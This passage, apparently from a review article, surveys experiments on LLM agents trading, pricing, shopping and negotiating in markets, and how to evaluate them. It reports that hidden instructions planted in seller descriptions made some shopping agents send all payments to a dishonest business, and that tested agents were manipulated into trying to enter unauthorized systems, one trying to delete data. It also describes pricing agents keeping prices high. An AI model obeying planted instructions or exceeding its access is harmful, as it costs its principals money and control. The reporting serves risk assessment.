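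One possible explanation is that the agents wanted to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their notes that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier moments in the runs and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. With a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone could hardly have moved prices in opposite directions.

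It is less clear that agents punished price cuts enough to deter them. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 on average in the next period. At that rate, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would still have gained. The agents may have reacted more strongly to large cuts than this average suggests, or they may have kept prices high because they expected a price war that would not have happened.

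The main result also held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent. But a high price alone is weak evidence of collusion, as it was in the rerun of Smith's auction.

### When it pays to follow the crowd

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy what others do. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tests whether LLM agents herd by rerunning a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees all earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

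In the first version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the second, the value changes only 15% of the time. The traders who receive signals know that it has changed, but the software that sets the price does not have this information. The price therefore reacts too slowly to trades, and following the crowd can be profitable.

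| | People | LLM agents | LLM agents told how to maximize profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: followed own signal | 46% | 61% | |
| First version: same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | |
| Second version: followed own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Second version: same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |

The results for LLM agents are averages over four models, now outdated, that behaved quite differently from one another. In the first version, Llama 3 followed its signal 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. When LLM agents ignored their signals in that version, they always traded against the crowd.

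Ignoring the crowd was often a mistake in the second version. In one case, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as though the earlier trades carried no information. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. Agents whose prompts explained how to maximize profit earned an average of 14.95 per decision, compared with 3.80 for the others.

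But better decisions can make the market worse at finding the asset's value. After two purchases in a row, a trader with a bad signal should still buy, because the asset's expected value is about 69 and its price is about 58. From then on, every well-informed trader buys regardless of their signal, so the trades add no new information. If the first two traders both received wrong signals, which happens 9% of the time, the rest keep buying a worthless asset. Agents that follow their own signals even then earn less, but their trades keep adding information to the market.

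Hansen and Lee conclude that LLM agents could reduce herding, but they acknowledge that firms may instruct their agents to herd when herding is profitable.

### A hundred shoppers and three hundred shops

Shopping agents could harm a market by all taking the same shortcut. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulates a market in which up to 100 agents shop for customers and 300 sell for restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays for one of their offers. If the purchase meets every need, the customer gains its value minus the price. Otherwise the customer loses the price.

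GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers when they were given the three best matches for each request. The agents did worse with an ordinary search tool. Lengthening the list of results from 3 businesses to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

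The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold.

Taking the first acceptable offer is sensible for a shopper whose time is valuable, and harmless if all the offers are equally good. It does more harm when every shopper does it. Suppose one restaurant replies in a second and charges $12, while another replies in three seconds and charges $10. If every agent buys from the first, the second gains nothing by being cheaper and may as well raise its price and pay for faster software. Bansal and colleagues warn of such a race for speed, but they did not observe one because the businesses in their market could not learn from earlier sales.

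Sellers can also exploit weaknesses that many agents share. The researchers had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. If only one shopper uses a vulnerable model, such a trick affects only that shopper's purchases, but if most shoppers use the same one, it can win the dishonest business most of the market.

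### The same agents under other rules

Some of these problems may come from the market's rules rather than the agents. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested this by giving the same models the same private values under five sets of rules. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total surplus of 120.

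| Efficiency | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: software matches sealed bids and asking prices | 92% | 98% | 64% | 100% | 89% |
| Double auction: traders arrive one at a time | 80% | 89% | 81% | 35% | 72% |
| Sellers post prices | 68% | 75% | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| Buyers post prices | 68% | 86% | 51% | 60% | 66% |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54% | 57% | 33% | 81% | 56% |

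The averages for the five rules span 32 points, while the models' averages across all rules span 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model in two of the markets and by far the worst in another, so testing it under only one rule could have made it look excellent or incompetent, depending on the rule.

The rules also limit what even perfect traders could achieve. If everyone in the bargaining market named their true value or cost, average efficiency would still be only 84%, because random pairing often matches the wrong buyers and sellers. About half of the gap between the call market and bargaining therefore comes from the pairing. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 81%, close to this limit.

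Who benefited also depended on the rules. Buyers received 84% of the surplus when sellers posted the prices and 14% when buyers did. The side that posted the prices gave up most of the surplus, much as GPT-4o did when it made concessionary offers in the chip game. Chupilkin did not run the same markets with people, so the experiment cannot show whether LLM agents are more sensitive to rules than human traders.

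What traders know about one another can matter as much as how they trade. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. Agents knew only how the others ranked by value or cost in one version, and knew the exact values and costs in another.

| Share of possible gains realized | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
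| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

A seller with a cost of 30 who learns that a buyer would pay 100 may ask for 90. If the buyer has learned the seller's cost and offers 40, they miss a trade worth 70 to them combined. Each price would have been good against a more accommodating opponent. Researchers saw this pattern in current, highly capable models, so it may not disappear as models improve.

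In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, tests with copies of one model did predict what happened in mixed markets. All six pairings of four models realized 5 to 15 points less of the gain when the agents knew the exact values. Agents in these auctions act once and cannot react to one another, whereas those in the forecasting market react for 50 periods, which gives small differences between models time to grow.

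### Errors that do not cancel

A market can absorb many individual mistakes if some traders guess too high and others too low. It cannot do so when they all make the same mistake. Suppose *n* agents estimate what a share is worth, and each is typically off by 10. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The typical error of their average estimate is

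10 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*)

| | 6 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ρ* = 0 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| *ρ* = 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| *ρ* = 0.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

When agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, 10,000 agents do no better than three or four independent ones, and adding more barely helps. If their errors were unrelated, 10,000 agents would almost eliminate the combined error.

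Using models from different companies reduces the correlation between agents' errors but may not remove it. In the mixed forecasting market, Saxena and colleagues found that 41% of the average squared error was common to the group. That share would have been about 17% if the six agents' errors had been unrelated. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.3, but this estimate is rough because the forecasts moved the price.

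Shared errors can have causes that few people would think to check. Hansen and Lee's agents never traded directly against their signals when good news was green and bad news was red, but they did so in 25% of decisions when the colors were swapped. A data supplier that made the same change could mislead many firms' agents at once.

The share prices near 14, the three models that forecast 60 and the low rate of herding support the expectation that LLM agents will calm markets. In these respects the agents differed from people, whose errors are also correlated, as human bubbles show. If a large share of traders kept buying below the fundamental value and selling above it, bubbles would be harder to start. Different kinds of software may also behave differently enough to offset one another. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that LLM investors differed systematically from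 investors based on Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, when deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund.

However, much of the evidence that LLM agents trade calmly comes from markets where the other traders were also calm, or from agents that passed up profits. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash stopped forecasting 60 once it cost them money, and Hansen and Lee's agents began to follow the crowd once their prompts explained how doing so could be profitable. Competition between firms will push agents to pursue such profits. The calm results are therefore weak evidence that markets will be stable, although the experiments are also too few and too simple to show that crashes would be frequent.

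Market stress is the most important case to test and the least tested. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) bases part of its argument on the assumption that the common element in agents' decisions grows under stress, and notes that no experiment has tested this. If the correlation is 0.1 on ordinary days and 0.9 in a crisis, measurements from ordinary days will make the market look much safer than it is.

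### What mixed markets could settle

Testing every combination of models is impractical. Fifteen models can fill six seats in 38,760 different ways, and 50 runs of each would require almost two million markets. A cheaper approach is to find out whether tests of single models can predict the mixtures:

1. Researchers show each model several hundred price histories, including steep rises and crashes that its own copies would never produce, and record its forecasts.
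2. They use these forecasts to simulate mixed markets and predict how often each mixture will form a bubble.
3. They run a few dozen of the mixtures with the actual models and compare the results with the predictions.

If the predictions are accurate, an exchange could test each new model separately and calculate what share of the market that model could safely occupy. If they are not, the exchange would have to test the combinations of models actually trading, and repeat the tests whenever a popular model changes.

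Researchers could use the same markets to measure how correlated the agents' errors are under stress. Halfway through a run, they would give every agent the same false report, such as a dividend cut that never happens, and compare the correlation before and after. Some of the traders should be people, who might doubt the report and keep the price near 60, or see the agents selling and sell even faster.

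## Whether the measured gap belongs to the model or to the test

In Chupilkin's experiment, how well a model traded depended partly on the market's rules. Prompts, page layouts and model updates can also make a model look better or worse than it is. Most of these problems can be fixed, but the fixes cost money, and few experiments use them all.

### Who writes the prompt

In most experiments, every agent receives a prompt that the researchers wrote. Real principals write their own, and some write better than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much this matters by having people write instructions for agents negotiating the sale of a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote one set for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. The agents then bargained with other participants' agents. If the talks failed,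 the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal because participants' bonuses depended on how much of that money their agents won.

Differences between the people who wrote the prompts accounted for 73% of the variation in the agents' bargaining outcomes, according to Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas and published notes on it. Randomness in LLM output therefore cannot be the only cause of the variation. The text of the prompts accounted for 63%, and the writers' measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, for 17%. These figures overlap because a person's traits affect what they write. When people bargained for themselves, the most common result was an even split, while the agents' results were at least as spread out. The researchers call the skill of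 instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in 2026 covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, according to Liang and Xu. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the prompts or from chance.

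The researchers had another model score each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy). Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more when they reached a deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and earns 40 points from each, while a dominant one closes 60 and earns 50 from each. The warm agent would earn 3,600 points and the dominant one 3,000. In the negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, warm agents did earn more overall.

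This doesn't prove that adding warmth to a prompt would raise earnings. Participants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better instructions otherwise. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that the overall winner's prompt had the agent work through goals and possible concessions before each offer. Another agent, among the best at claiming value, tried to trick its counterparts into revealing private information. That tactic works only if the other side's model reveals the information, so even a prompt's success depends partly on the models.

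### Why prompts mattered in one place and hardly in another

In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents told to bargain hard did no better than others, and in Project Swap the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The most important is how much the prompts varied. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies. Project Deal's participants talked with Claude for a few minutes, and Claude put similar questions to all of them. Suppose that prompts shift a car's price by typically $500 when people write whole strategies but by $100 when an interviewer collects their wishes. Changing the model shifts it by $200, and luck by $300. Variation adds up in squares, so in an experiment with one model and self-written strategies, prompts account for

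500² / (500² + 300²) = 74%

of the variation. In an experiment with several models and interviews, they account for

100² / (100² + 200² + 300²) = 7%

and models for 29%. Both results can be right, but neither shows whether prompts or models matter more in general. Liang and Xu gave all their agents the same basic prompt, so their main comparison could not have found an effect of who wrote it. The tournament used a single model and could not have found an effect of models.

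The choice of model may also matter. Vaccaro and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests, so their tournament may overstate how much a prompt can do with other models. In *PieArena*, extra structure to guide an agent's reasoning about a negotiation improved weaker models a lot and the strongest models much less. Project Deal's agents ran on newer models than GPT-4o-mini and may have needed less guidance. But Imas and colleagues report "not much of a difference" with better models.

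Stakes could be a third reason. In the car negotiation, each side could gain money only at the other's expense, and participants could win a bonus. Employees selling a lamp to a colleague had less reason to write instructions aimed at getting the highest possible price.

Researchers can collect prompts from many people, run each prompt on every model, and measure how much the prompt and the model each contribute to the gap. They can also check whether a model does well only with certain prompts. A gap that appears only with badly written prompts still matters if most customers write badly. But such a gap is a reason to help customers with their instructions, and a better model might not close it.

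### The same products in a different order

An invariance test changes something that should make no difference and checks whether the agent's choice changes. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues ran one on shopping agents in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online store whose pages showed eight products in two rows of four, and asked each agent to pick a good one for a typical person. For each of eight product types, they generated 500 pages with the products in random positions. They also varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels at random.

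Because the positions were random, products in the top row were no better on average than those below. The researchers estimated how much each position added to a product's appeal. The table shows how often, based on those estimates, each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. Without any position effect, every number would be 12.5%.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
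|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, left to right | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% |
| Bottom row, left to right | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% price increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If the researchers had kept the products in one order, they would have mistaken some of these position effects for product preferences. GPT-4.1 would have appeared to prefer whichever product was in the top left corner, and Claude Sonnet 4 the product next to it. Shuffling the products removes this error and leaves the real differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 still chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while each of the other two models chose it about 25% of the time.

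Shuffling makes the comparison fair, but position still influences the agent's choices. A customer's agent sees the store's page in only one order and may overpay because of it. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a page.

It can be hard to tell which details are irrelevant. When a product carried the label "Overall Pick", its chance of selection rose from 10% to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to between 20% and 24% with the other two models. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the agents had no way to detect this, and in a real store such a label may indicate quality. A high position may also indicate quality, since many stores list popular products first. A preference for the middle columns is harder to defend, as is a position preference that persists when the agent is told to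 ignore position.

People also favor products near the top of a page. Allouah and colleagues tested no human participants, so their results show that agents fall short of a consistent chooser, but not whether people would have done better.

Similar tests work in other markets. A researcher can rename the traders, reverse the order of the offers or swap colors, as Hansen and Lee did with good and bad news. Liang and Xu's negotiations without messages were a test of this kind.

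### A preference or a mistake

Suppose a manager has an agent assign two workers an eight-hour job and a two-hour job. Ana produces $10 an hour and Ben $6, and each is paid the value they produce.

| | Ana earns | Ben earns | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the long job | $80 | $12 | $92 | $68 |
| Ben gets the long job | $20 | $48 | $68 | $28 |

The manager asks the agent to consider both the total and how evenly Ana and Ben share it, and the agent gives Ben the long job. We can't tell from this choice alone whether the agent put equality first or miscalculated.

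*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) separates these explanations in a longer task of this kind, in which an agent assigns workers to jobs over many periods and can look back at earlier results. The paper first measures the agent's tendency by giving it both goals and recording where its choices fall between the highest total and the most equal division. It calls this a litmus test, because no score is better than another. It then measures competence by giving the agent only one of the goals. In the example, an agent that gives Ana the long job when told to maximize the total can find that answer, so its earlier choice looks like a preference.

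GPT-4o put more weight on equality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when the researchers asked for both goals. Both models did well when they had only one goal, so the difference probably reflects how they balance the two. (These models are long outdated, but the method applies to any model.)

Researchers also need to know how reliable a tendency is. An agent that gives Ben the long job in 19 out of 20 identical trials has a fairly settled way of making the trade-off. If it does so in only 10, its choices are evenly split, and a manager could not predict the next decision from the average.

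A competence check could also have shown whether poor arithmetic explains why the LLM agents gained little from their own offers in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game. The researchers could have told each agent what the chips were worth to the other players and asked for the most profitable offer that someone would accept. An agent that failed would have had trouble with the calculation. If it succeeded but still asked for little in the real game, the explanation would have to be caution, generosity or a poor guess about what the others wanted.

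### Which version of the model

Many statements about how LLMs make decisions are true of only some versions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models, all now outdated: an older model, a small newer one and a large newer one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models answered 16 questions that psychologists had used to study human errors.

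Some questions concern preferences. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a certain gain of $500 and a 50% chance of winning another $1,000. In another, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Either way, the choice is between $1,500 for sure and an equal chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and gamble in the second. A taste for safety or for risk cannot explain both answers. A supplier could exploit an agent with the same habit by describing a risky contract in terms of losses.

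Other questions concern beliefs, such as forecasts. In a related task, models forecast a series of numbers that tended to drift back toward its average. If the average is 100, the latest number is 120, and half of any deviation usually carries over to the next number, the best forecast is 110. A forecaster who thinks 80% carries over would say 116, and an agent that made this error about demand would order too much stock after a period of high demand. Among newer models, small ones overestimated how much carries over, as people do, while large ones came close to the true rate.

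The two kinds of error changed in opposite directions as models became newer and larger. The table gives the researchers' own examples.

| | Older model | Newer, small | Newer, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: preference questions answered as most people do | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemini: belief questions answered correctly | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A rise from one to four out of six questions could easily be chance, but a rise from two to ten out of ten is very unlikely to be, so the evidence about beliefs is stronger, at least in this family. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improve their grasp of statistics, but they did not test either explanation. Meta's large model was also an exception, answering the belief questions less rationally than the other three.

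Whether newer models appear to decide more rationally therefore depends on what the test measures, preferences or forecasts. Stronger models do not always do better, even on tasks with a correct answer. Liang and Xu cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which more capable models overthought inventory decisions and became less rational.

An instruction to behave like a rational investor reduced both kinds of error only modestly. Prompts that added useful information to this instruction did not work. As with the shoppers told to ignore position, naming the error in a prompt does not reliably remove it.

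A model update can also change an agent's behavior even when its instructions stay the same. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row in Allouah and colleagues' store to favoring the top. A result therefore applies to the exact version tested, which researchers should state. Firms should repeat a short set of tests before they switch to a new version.

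### Experiments that the model has read about

The two gambles above come from a 1979 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that many textbooks discuss. A model's training data may include both what most people choose and why economists call those choices inconsistent. The model could give either answer from memory, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it would decide well about an unfamiliar contract.

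If LLMs mostly retrieve the solutions of famous games from memory, as Teo argues, they should play worse, or at least differently, in games whose solutions are not in their training data. Teo proposes several tests but does not run them. One is to describe a game in new words and check whether the model's choices stay the same.

New wording is a fairly weak disguise, because a good model may recognize a prisoner's dilemma in a story about two rival bakeries. Changing the numbers so that the famous answer becomes wrong is a stronger test. In the usual guessing game, the target is two thirds of the average and the equilibrium is 0. Suppose the target is instead two thirds of the average plus 10. In equilibrium everyone chooses the same number *x*, so

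*x* = (2/3)*x* + 10

and *x* = 30. A model that answers 0 has probably recalled the original game. One that answers 30 has worked out the new one, or at least applied a general method to it.

Changing a task can also make it harder to understand, so people's scores may fall too. Chen and colleagues saw this when they quoted prices differently. People and models should therefore both play the original and changed versions. If the model's score falls by 20 points and people's by 15, memory explains at most a small part of the model's original score. If people's scores hardly change, memory becomes a much better explanation.

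Researchers can also generate new problems. In the purchasing task in EconEvals, an agent has a budget and a price list of bundles, such as $2 for two units of one product and three of another. It proposes a purchase plan, learns how good the plan was, and can try again for 100 periods. A hidden formula determines the plan's quality, so the agent has to learn from its attempts and could not reliably give the best answer on the first try, however much text it was trained on. The software can generate as many new price lists as researchers want and make them longer as models improve.

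Tasks of this kind may also show gaps between models that don't appear in quiz scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored between 80% and 82% on 1,000 questions about economic reasoning, but researchers could tell the models apart on most of the EconEvals tasks.

Purchasing managers learn from textbooks, so a firm need not object if an agent also remembers a useful solution. The firm should object only if the test consists of textbook problems and the purchasing problems it actually faces are different.

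### A thousand runs are not a thousand subjects

A thousand runs of one model with one prompt are more like one person answering a thousand times than like a thousand people, each with their own habits. The runs can show precisely how the model behaves with that prompt, but they give little evidence of how it would behave with another.

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's average share of the surplus across the prompts that customers might write. Average shares differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single negotiations with the same prompt differ with a standard deviation of 15. With *m* prompts and *n* negotiations per prompt, the standard error of the average is

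√(10²/*m* + 15²/(*m* × *n*))

More negotiations per prompt shrink only the second term. The table compares ways to spend 1,000 negotiations.

| Prompts | Negotiations per prompt | Standard error if every run counts as independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With only one prompt, the researcher would think the result was about 20 times more precise than it is, and could not detect the mistake from the data. For a firm that will always use that exact prompt, the small standard error is the right one.

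Claims about LLMs in general have the same weakness when they rest on a few models. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the three older baseline models signed loss-making contracts in 19% of deals. Treating the roughly 700 deals as independent gives a standard error of 1.5 points. But the rates for the individual models were 36%, 20% and 3%. Treating each model as one observation raises the standard error to almost 10 points, and the 95% interval for older models in general then runs from zero to about 60%. This calculation also treats the three models as a random sample, which they are not. The data show that two particular models signed many bad contracts, but are much weaker evidence about older models as a group.

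Patterns across a small number of models can also arise by chance. Fish and colleagues found that more patient models tended to be more collusive, but cautioned that having only three models gave them little statistical power. Two unrelated rankings of three models have a one in six chance of matching perfectly.

Vaccaro and colleagues were right to calculate standard errors for their analysis of warmth that allow for similar results whenever the same agent or the same pair appears. Each agent took part in hundreds of negotiations, so the evidence about warmth rests on about 250 prompts rather than 120,000 independent negotiations. All the agents ran on a single model, however, and more prompts would not show whether warmth helps agents that run on another.

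### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a firm wants to know whether LLM agents negotiate supply contracts better than its buyers do. It could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whom the answer should cover. If it is one model with one prompt, many runs of that pair are enough. A claim about a model needs many prompts, and a claim about LLMs needs many models too.
2. Have about 30 buyers write instructions from the same description of the task, and run every set on each of four models. The buyers also negotiate for themselves, with the same information and the same time limit.
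3. Generate new costs, quantities and deadlines for each contract, and include some contracts for which a well-known textbook answer would be wrong.
4. Shuffle names and the order of options, and reword some of the contracts without changing the payoffs. Record how often the decisions change, for people as well as agents.
5. Give each agent a version with one goal and all the relevant facts, to find out whether it can calculate the best offer. Repeat some identical cases to see whether it chooses the same way each time.
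6. Before looking at the results, set the smallest difference that would matter to the firm, as in a test for equality. Calculate standard errors by prompt writer, and by model for any claim about LLMs in general.
7. Record the exact model versions, and repeat a small part of the test after every update.

Running 25 negotiations for each combination of prompt and model takes 3,000 in total, less than a third of the number Liang and Xu ran. If prompts and runs vary as much as in the example above, each model's average share would have a standard error of about 2 points. The buyers' time would probably cost more than the computing.

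## What a measured gap says about deployment risk

A firm that runs a fair comparison learns whether its agent negotiates better than its buyers do, but not how much money the agent could lose in a year. The possible loss also depends on things the comparison leaves out, such as how many contracts the agent will sign and with whom.

### From an experiment to a loss

The firm needs to answer six questions to draw a conclusion about risk from an experiment. Comparing LLM agents with people or purpose-built algorithms helps answer some of them.

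| Question | Where the answer comes from | What a comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent err? | Experiments with assigned values | Whether staff or a simpler program would err less |
| How much does an error cost? | The size of the firm's contracts and its right to cancel them | Little, unless everyone handles the same contracts |
| How many decisions will it make? | The firm's plans | Nothing |
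| Do errors strike together? | Tests with many agents at once | Something, if the test compares groups and not only averages |
| Do counterparts look for the errors? | Deliberate attempts to trick the agent | Whether the same tricks work on people |
| Does anyone notice? | Tests of the firm's own controls | Little, unless staff go through the same controls |

Multiplying the first three answers gives the expected loss. If an agent signs 100,000 contracts a year and 0.1% of them lose $500 each, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. An agent that signs the same number and never makes a losing deal, but overpays by $5 on each contract, costs the firm $500,000. A small average gap can therefore cost more than rare large mistakes.

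The error rate has to refer to the same unit as the count. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, warns in its June 2026 draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal and make an error in any of them. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a task with 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. A test of single decisions would measure only the 0.1% error rate per step and make the agent look much safer than it is.

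The draft also describes a large bank that was developing a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the simpler model already in use. In tests the new model did not consistently do so, and its training data turned out not to represent the data it would encounter in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. It needed to answer only the first question, because there is little reason to use a more complicated model that performs no better, whereas a firm whose agent wins the comparison still has to answer the other five.

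### No failures in 720 negotiations

The flagship models in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations signed no loss-making contract in 720 attempts. This does not mean that they never would. If the true rate is *p* and the negotiations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^720. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

At that rate, 100,000 contracts would include about 415 that lose money. The true number may be zero, but 720 clean negotiations cannot rule out 400. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same bound.)

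Even this bound is too optimistic for most purposes, because the 720 negotiations were spread over three models and a firm will usually deploy one. Each model had 240 clean negotiations, which gives an upper bound of 1.2% for each one.

The negotiations may also not be independent, since each of the 48 combinations of model, demand, patience and first mover was run 15 times. The bound rises with the correlation between runs.

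| Correlation between repetitions | Equivalent number of independent negotiations | Upper bound | Loss-making contracts in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 415 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1.0% | 990 |
| 1 | 48 | 6.1% | 6,050 |

The last row is an extreme case, but a correlation of 0.1 already more than doubles the bound. No negotiation produced a loss, so the data give no estimate of how strongly losses would be correlated.

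These bounds apply only to contracts like those in the experiment, with the same kind of prompt and a counterpart that was not trying to deceive anyone. Under those conditions, more testing can tighten the bounds, but slowly. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a firm needs about 30,000 independent negotiations without a failure.

### Losses that an average hides

An average gap is even less informative about rare, large losses. Suppose one purchasing agent earns its firm $1,000 on every contract. A second earns $1,100 on 99.9% of contracts, but on the remaining 0.1% it misreads a quantity, orders far too much and loses $200,000. The second agent's true average is about $899 per contract, so the firm should prefer the first.

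A test of 720 contracts has a 49% chance of containing none of those large losses. In that case the second agent appears to be 10% better, and because all its results are identical, the estimate looks perfectly precise. A larger sample of ordinary contracts would eventually reveal the problem. Fewer tests would be needed if the firm chose contracts that are likely to cause such errors, for example with quantities in dozens or prices in another currency. It would then have to estimate how often it receives such contracts.

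### Errors that come together and errors that someone looks for

The same error rate can also spread losses very differently over time, depending on whether the errors are related. A firm that signs 400 contracts on each of 250 working days, with a 0.1% error rate, will sign about 100 bad contracts a year. If the errors are unrelated, there will hardly ever be more than four on the same day. If they all come from a shared flaw, such as a faulty data feed, that affects every contract on one day in a thousand, the firm will go about four years on average without an error and then sign 400 bad contracts in one day. At $500 each, they would cost $200,000.

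A comparison of average payoffs cannot distinguish these two firms. Results from the mixed forecasting market suggest that agents built on different companies' models can also share errors, so a firm's competitors and suppliers may do badly on the same day it does.

Counterparts can raise the error rate on purpose. The Financial Stability Board's draft lists several ways to do this, including hiding instructions in the material an agent reads and planting false data in its stored memory. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the board's final report describes tests at a large life insurance company. Agents in those tests could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one tried to delete data files.

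If 5% of suppliers learn a trick that works half the time, 2,500 of the firm's 100,000 contracts will go wrong, about six times the upper bound from the 720 clean negotiations. No number of tests with honest counterparts would have revealed this. People fall for tricks too, but a fraudster who deceives one buyer has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. A message that deceives one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Risk managers therefore have good reason to take the "more adversarial approach" that Mannix (2026) recommends in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*.

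The longer a flaw lasts, the more it costs. A flaw that loses $500 on 1% of contracts costs this firm $2,000 a day. That adds up to $10,000 if someone finds it within a week and $500,000 if it takes a year. Principals may be slow to find it, since the users in Project Deal gave no clear sign of noticing that weaker agents had gotten them worse terms.

### Safeguards are part of what a firm deploys

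Firms rarely let a model spend money without controls. Liang and Xu note that commercial purchasing agents are surrounded by controls such as approval rules, databases for verifying costs, procedures for passing a case to a person, and human sign-off. They deliberately left all of these out, because controls would have made it hard to tell whether a good contract was due to the model or to the rules around it. Their failure rates therefore apply to the model alone and may greatly overstate the risk of the finished system.

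An automated profit check, one line of code comparing each side's expected revenue with its costs, would have blocked every loss-making contract in the experiment, including those signed by GPT-4o-mini, which had the most. Liang and Xu consider such a check necessary for weaker models.

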